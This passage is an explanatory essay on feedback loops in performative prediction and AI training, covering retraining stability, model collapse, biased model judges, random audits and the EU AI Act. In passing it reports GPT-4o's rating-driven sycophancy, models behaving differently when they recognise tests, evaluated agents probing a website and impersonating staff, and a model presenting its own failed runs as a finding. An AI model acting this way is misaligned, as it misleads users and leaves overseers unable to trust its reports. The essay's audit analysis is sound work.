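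Using data on 18,357 real loan applicants, Perdomo and colleagues simulated applicants adjusting three entries, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the simulated applicants adjusted only a little and failed to settle when they adjusted a lot.

The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever an agency uses it. This may be reasonable for loan applications over a few months. It would not hold for the Bronx in the 1970s, where reopening a fire company could not bring back the buildings that had burned.

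### A stable model can be the worst one

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an agency can always find forecasts that match the resulting outcomes on average, however strongly the forecasts affect them. It can do this efficiently, even if outcomes jump at a threshold. For yes-or-no outcomes, such forecasts are also stable.

Forecasts that retraining leaves unchanged can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less often if it is higher. If an agency picks at random between 50 percent and a value just above it, the event will happen about half the time, as forecast, so retraining gives the agency no reason to change its forecasts. But their average squared error is about 0.25, which is about as high as it gets in this example.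 A forecast of either 0 or 100 percent would reduce the error to 0.01. An evaluator who checked only whether the event happened as often as forecast would approve the random forecasts despite their much larger error.

Researchers often settle for a stable model anyway. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable model is easier to find and verify, and the main methods for reaching one require only retraining. *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that the result may be unfair as well as inaccurate. To find a better model, an agency has to learn what would happen under models it is not using, usually by deliberately varying its decisions.

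### Retraining under strong feedback

The convergence condition of 2020 covers only models with limited influence on the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also work when the influence is strong, if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Suppose a video's average watch time is *s* + *βf*, where *s* reflects its quality and *f* is the platform's prediction, which determines how prominently the video appears. Hardt adds a penalty *δ* for large predictions, so that each retraining gives

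new prediction = (*s* + *βf*)/(1 + *δ*)

The predictions converge if the absolute value of *β* is less than 1 + *δ*. In this invented example, *β* is 2. The weaker video has a quality of 10 and the better one has a quality of 20, but the platform starts out favoring the weaker one.

| Retraining round | No penalty: weaker, better | Penalty of 4: weaker, better |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 10 | 30, 10 |
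| 1 | 70, 40 | 14, 8 |
| 2 | 150, 100 | 7.6, 7.2 |
| 3 | 310, 220 | 5.0, 6.9 |
| Long run | Grow without limit | 3.3, 6.7 |

The penalty lets the better video overtake the weaker one after three rounds, instead of staying behind forever. The ranking is then correct, but actual watch times are five times the predictions. A correct ranking is enough for ordering videos, but deciding how many patrol cars a city needs requires accurate predictions.

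The ranking can also fail if feedback is stronger for some cases than for others. If *β* were 3 for one video and 1 for another of equal quality, the same penalty would leave their predictions in a ratio of two to one. Every kind of case must also keep appearing in the data, so the method does not work for a patrol system that has stopped visiting some areas. The part of the outcome that does not depend on the model may also be biased, as residents' calls are when people in some neighborhoods avoid the police.

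Hardt's equations also offer an easy way to measure feedback. With no penalty, the ratio of each change in a prediction to the previous change equals *β*. The lender's forecast rose by 4 points and then by 0.8, a ratio of 0.2, which is how strongly its forecasts affected defaults. This works only if nothing else changes. If a recession began between the two retrainings, the lender would mistake part of the recession's effect for feedback.

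## Applying the checks to AI systems that learn from their own use

A language model's output can affect later training through user ratings, text that developers collect, or grades that one model gives another. All three routes can form feedback loops, although developers control some of the links better than others.

| Loop | Output | Decisions taken on it | Data that return |
|---|---|---|---|
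| User approval | Answers to users | Users rate answers, and the developer favors the kind they like | Ratings and usage figures |
| Model-written text | Text and images | People publish it, and developers collect it | Web pages and artificial training examples |
| Models as graders | Answers and grades | The developer keeps the highest-graded answers or releases the highest-scoring model | Grades and the examples they selected |

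### Training on user approval

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, used these ratings to train an update to its GPT-4o model. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the ratings were an additional signal. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

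Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it, judging by measures such as ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no pre-release test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

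The user trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of honest comments on their business plans and 75 percent of flattering ones. A flattering model will score higher in a trial that counts ratings, and adding more users will only make the result look more certain. A police department makes the same mistake when it judges a patrol formula by the arrests made where the formula sent officers.

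It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its account does not compare versions trained with and without the ratings. The episode also does not show flattery building up over repeated rounds, because OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

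OpenAI already had deliberate variation because it gave the new version to only some users during the trial. It needed a better outcome to compare, such as how often each version agreed with a false claim. Outside researchers could provide an independent measure by writing such claims and keeping them out of the training data. For a random audit, OpenAI would pick ordinary conversations at random, whether or not anyone had rated them, and ask experts if the answers were sound. The neglected errors are bad answers that users liked, so the audit should count those separately.

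OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers, but they may differ from other users, so they can't replace a random sample. The account does not mention a random audit of ordinary conversations.

### Training on model-written text

People publish model-written text on the web, and developers collect it along with other text. Developers also use model-written text on purpose. For example, OpenAI trains its models partly on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, but its account does not give the proportion from each.

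Repeating this process can cause model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the best-known study of this, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024. In that study, rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behavior narrowed.

Suppose one text in 1,000 is about a certain rare disease. A developer trains a model on 1,000 human texts, has it write 1,000 more, trains the next model only on those, and so on. The first sample has a 37 percent chance of containing nothing about the disease, in which case the topic never comes back. After ten rounds, the topic has an 84 percent chance of having disappeared, even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

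*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when model output fully replaces human data, for data that follow a bell-shaped distribution. After *T* rounds, the expected distance from the true distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

1 − exp(−*T*²*d*/(128π*n*))

Here *d* is the effective number of dimensions in the data, and *n* is the size of the smallest sample used in any round. If *d*/*n* is 0.01, the minimum damage is 0.002 after ten rounds, 0.22 after 100 and 0.63 after 200. The minimum is small in early rounds, but the actual damage can be much larger. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few rounds when each round includes too little fresh human data.

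Sources seem to disagree about how much human data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* concludes that even 1 percent changes the qualitative picture, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small, fixed proportions are insufficient and that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. The disease example suggests how both could be right. Let *h* be the share of fresh human text in each round, *v* the variance that comes from sampling a limited number of texts, and *V*ₜ the variance of the topic's frequency after *t* rounds. Then approximately

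*V*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *h*)²*V*ₜ + *v*

The next table applies this to a large collection of texts. It gives the typical error as a multiple of the error from one round of purely human text.

| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 3.2 | 10 | Grows until the topic disappears |
| 1% fresh human text each round | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
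| 10% fresh human text each round | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% fresh human text each round | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All earlier text kept, new model text added | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With one percent human text, the error stops growing, but only after it has become seven times as large. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as any error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give, so a model can collapse by this definition and still be useful.

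*Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is separate from whether errors build up over rounds. The error at which improvement stops can be very small. If 0.1 percent of the texts come from a model that never mentions the disease, the disease's estimated frequency will stay 0.1 percent too low however many texts the developer adds.

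The last row of the table shows the benefit of keeping old data. As in the urn model of patrols, each new batch changes the proportions less than the one before. But the model doesn't get better either, whereas 100 rounds' worth of human text would cut its error to a tenth. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that accumulating data cannot improve performance over successive rounds.

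A model needs new information to improve. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates many candidate questions in each round and selects a limited number that target the model's current weaknesses. A strong, verified labeler supplies the answers. The developer then retrains the original base model on all the verified data so far, so one round's faulty settings do not carry over into the next. The method depends on the labeler being right, and if the labeler is another model, its mistakes can still enter every round.

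Many of these remedies don't work for text from the open web. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that they assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text or has correct labels. Filtering out AI-generated text helps only partly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that detectors missed about 26 percent of AI-generated passages that imitated scientific writing. If models wrote 400 of 1,000 scientific passages, a detector with that miss rate would leave 104 of them. Even if it removed no human text, models would have written about 15 percent of what remained.

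People reviewing a random sample of training data would also have trouble recognizing model output, at least in images. American adults correctly identified only 54 percent of AI-generated images from models released since 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A random audit should therefore use records of where each sampled item came from instead of relying on reviewers' judgment.

Developers could commission new human writing, keep it out of training, and use it as an independent measure. They could also vary the loop deliberately by training small models on collections with different shares of model-written text. They are most likely to neglect errors on rare subjects, because losing a subject that makes up one text in 1,000 barely changes an average score. Published experiments on mixed data don't show how much model-written text is in a commercial model's training set or whether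 its developer runs such checks.

### Models grading models

Expert grading is slow and expensive, as RAND notes in a comparison of five automated grading methods. Developers and researchers therefore increasingly use models to grade other models' answers. If those grades determine what enters the next training set, the next model will learn to write answers that the grading model scores highly.

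Model judges have known biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists studies in which answers received better grades because of their position, length or tone. Judges also tend to favor their own answers.

Suppose a human answer deserves 80 points and a model's answer deserves 75, but the judge gives its own writing ten extra points. The developer keeps the model's answer, discards the human one, and trains the next model without the better answer. If the new judge has the same bias, it will probably score the result highly.

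A model that grades its own answer highly may be biased, or the answer may really be the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. If a model ranks its own answer first and outside judges rank it third on average, the difference suggests a bias of two places. Every judge in the study ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did. The bias was about as large when a judge ranked both answers from its model family.

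Hiding which model had written each answer would not have protected against the bias, since showing the judges the models' names reduced it by about 8 percent. Removing the grading criteria did not weaken the bias either.

Outside model judges are not a fully independent measure, because they may share the same preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models that function like them. It uses a fully crossed design, in which judges from each model family grade answers from every family, but no judge grades its own. This is a good form of deliberate variation, but if judges from every family reward the same fault, comparing them will not reveal it. Tasks with checkable answers can reveal such faults, and so can human experts who grade without knowing who wrote each answer.

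The same problem can affect measurements of AI progress. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long changes to OpenAI's public Codex code would take an experienced engineer working without AI. By their estimates, 8 percent of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2 percent a year earlier. If the models overestimated every task by half, a day estimated at 24 hours would contain only 16 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do unaided. A constant overestimate would make the 8 percent figure misleading, but it could not easily explain the rise from 2 percent.

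A developer could audit an automated judge by drawing a random sample of its grades and having experts grade the same answers. The sample should include answers the judge rejected, because good answers that are wrongly kept out of the training set are the errors this loop neglects. OpenAI's 2025 account describes experts trying out whole models, but it doesn't describe them checking a random sample of automated grades. Most of the evidence on judges' biases comes from academics and outside evaluators.

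### Estimating the errors nobody flagged

Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions and a filter flags 2,000 of them for review. Reviewers find that 600 of those were wrong. If nobody checks the rest, the system appears to have an error rate of 0.6 percent.

The operator then draws 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged decisions at random, and reviewers find 20 wrong. The estimated number of missed errors is

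98,000 × 20/1,000 = 1,960

The 95 percent range for the error rate among unflagged decisions is

0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000)

or about 1.1 to 2.9 percent. Multiplying the unrounded limits by 98,000 gives roughly 1,100 to 2,800 missed errors.

The system therefore made about 2,560 errors, and the filter caught about 23 percent of them (range 18 to 35 percent). The filter is still useful, because a flagged decision is 15 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But a filter retrained only on flagged cases would keep missing the same kinds of error.

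Halving the width of the range would take about 4,000 random checks instead of 1,000. A larger sample would not correct the reviewers' own mistakes, which matter more when errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly reject one correct decision in 100, about ten of the 20 apparent errors in the sample will be correct decisions, and the true number of missed errors will be closer to 1,000.

A sample of 1,000 is also too small to reliably find very rare failures. If one unflagged decision in 10,000 has a dangerous fault, the sample will miss the fault about nine times in ten. Even if the sample contains no dangerous decisions, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or nearly 300 of the 98,000. An operator looking for rare dangers needs to sample high-risk cases more heavily and weight the results, as tax researchers do.

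### How far the historical comparison holds

The old systems could affect outcomes only through officials, who could ignore them. St. Louis commanders stopped asking for the computer's reports, and tax examiners dropped returns that the score had selected. A chatbot's answer usually reaches the user directly, so the link from output to action is often stronger than it was in the old systems. People still choose which model to release, and some of those at OpenAI had doubts about the April update.

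Modern loops can also run much faster. If an error grows by 5 percent with each retraining, an operator who retrains annually will see it grow by 5 percent in a year. If the operator retrains weekly, the error will be more than 11 times its original size after 50 weeks. Developers can also respond faster. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday and started restoring the old version on Monday. But restoring an old version does not undo decisions that users made on the newer version's advice or remove text they have already published.

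A single model can serve hundreds of millions of people, so even a rare fault can affect many of them. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a fault that affected one in 10,000 would have reached 50,000 people a week. A worldwide release also leaves no unaffected group for comparison unless the developer keeps some users on the old version.

The comparison is weakest where outputs spread beyond the operator's records. The tax agency knew which returns it had audited and each return's chance of selection in its random samples. Nobody knows the chance that a particular model-written page will enter another company's training data, so developers can't calculate the usual sampling weights. No single developer can fix the loop, because one company's output can be used to train another company's model.

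Many AI outputs also lack an agreed correct answer. A tax return has a correct figure, at least in principle, but experts may disagree about personal advice or a philosophical argument. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to score such arguments, they fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The difference is one of degree, since welfare reviewers also had to decide whether a missing form was really an error, and psychiatrists had no precise definition of a dangerous patient. An audit of such outputs should report both the error rate and how often reviewers disagree.

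A taxpayer files a return before the agency decides whether to audit it, so learning of the audit cannot change what was filed. A model, however, may recognize a test question and behave differently. Checking a random sample of ordinary outputs after the model has produced them avoids much of this problem. It only partly solves the problem for AI agents, which can take actions and might interfere with the records or the test itself. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, agents in another organization's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, though they accessed no private data.

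### Why checking can be both cheaper and harder

An audit sample does not have to grow with the system. A random sample of 1,000 decisions gives nearly the same margin of error whether the system has made 98,000 decisions or 98 million. Developers can also keep complete logs and draw the sample in seconds.

AI developers can easily make some comparisons that the old agencies could not. A developer can give the same question to the old model and the new one and compare the answers, while Kansas City could not police the same beat in two ways on the same night. But the answers don't show what the user would have done after reading each one. To learn that, the developer has to assign users to the models at random and follow them over time.

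Random assignment is easy to arrange in software. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight working hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, so the speed-up may be quite different for other work.

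Model judges can also make human audits more precise. In the sampling example, suppose a judge checks all 98,000 unflagged decisions and marks 2,450 as wrong. In the random sample of 1,000, it marks 25 as wrong, while people agree with 19 of those and find one it missed. The judge's rate is therefore half a percentage point too high, or 490 decisions out of 98,000. Subtracting 490 from 2,450 gives the same estimate as before, 1,960, but the 95 percent range narrows to about 1,450 to 2,470. Federal officials combined two sets of findings in a similar way when they rechecked part of each state's welfare reviews. The gain depends on close agreement between the judge and the human reviewers. If people had confirmed only 16 of 30 errors the judge marked and found four it had missed, the range would have been almost as wide as with no judge.

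The checks still require expert time above all, especially for long or open-ended work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment but set the limit on output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone reading only the conclusion could easily have accepted it, so the reviewer had to check how the experiment worked. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks. None met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, so a high ranking could not replace this kind of review.

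Progress in AI can also change the tests used to measure it. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Removing it made sense for a test of what remains difficult, but a test that keeps dropping solved tasks will understate improvement over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

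### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly covers feedback loops. It requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. If these systems continue to learn after they go on the market or into use, paragraph 4 also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Providers must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

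These duties do not yet apply. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems and a year later for those built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

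Under the new timetable, the requirements apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS give the same dates.

A welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably belong to the earlier group. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it learns from user ratings, so Article 15 would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update. It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its provider keeps each version fixed and replaces it every few months. If such a system does not count, the paragraph would not cover many loops that run through periodic retraining.

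The wording of Article 15 suits selective observation better than outcome change, because a lender's forecast can cause some defaults without showing obvious bias. The article does not specify random audits or any other method, so its effect will depend heavily on the technical standards and on how regulators interpret "appropriate" measures.

The amendment makes it easier to check AI systems for bias. The act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended this permission, with the same safeguards, to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A benefits office could therefore compare error rates between ethnic groups in a random sample without having to estimate people's ethnicity, which researchers had to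 do with American tax records.
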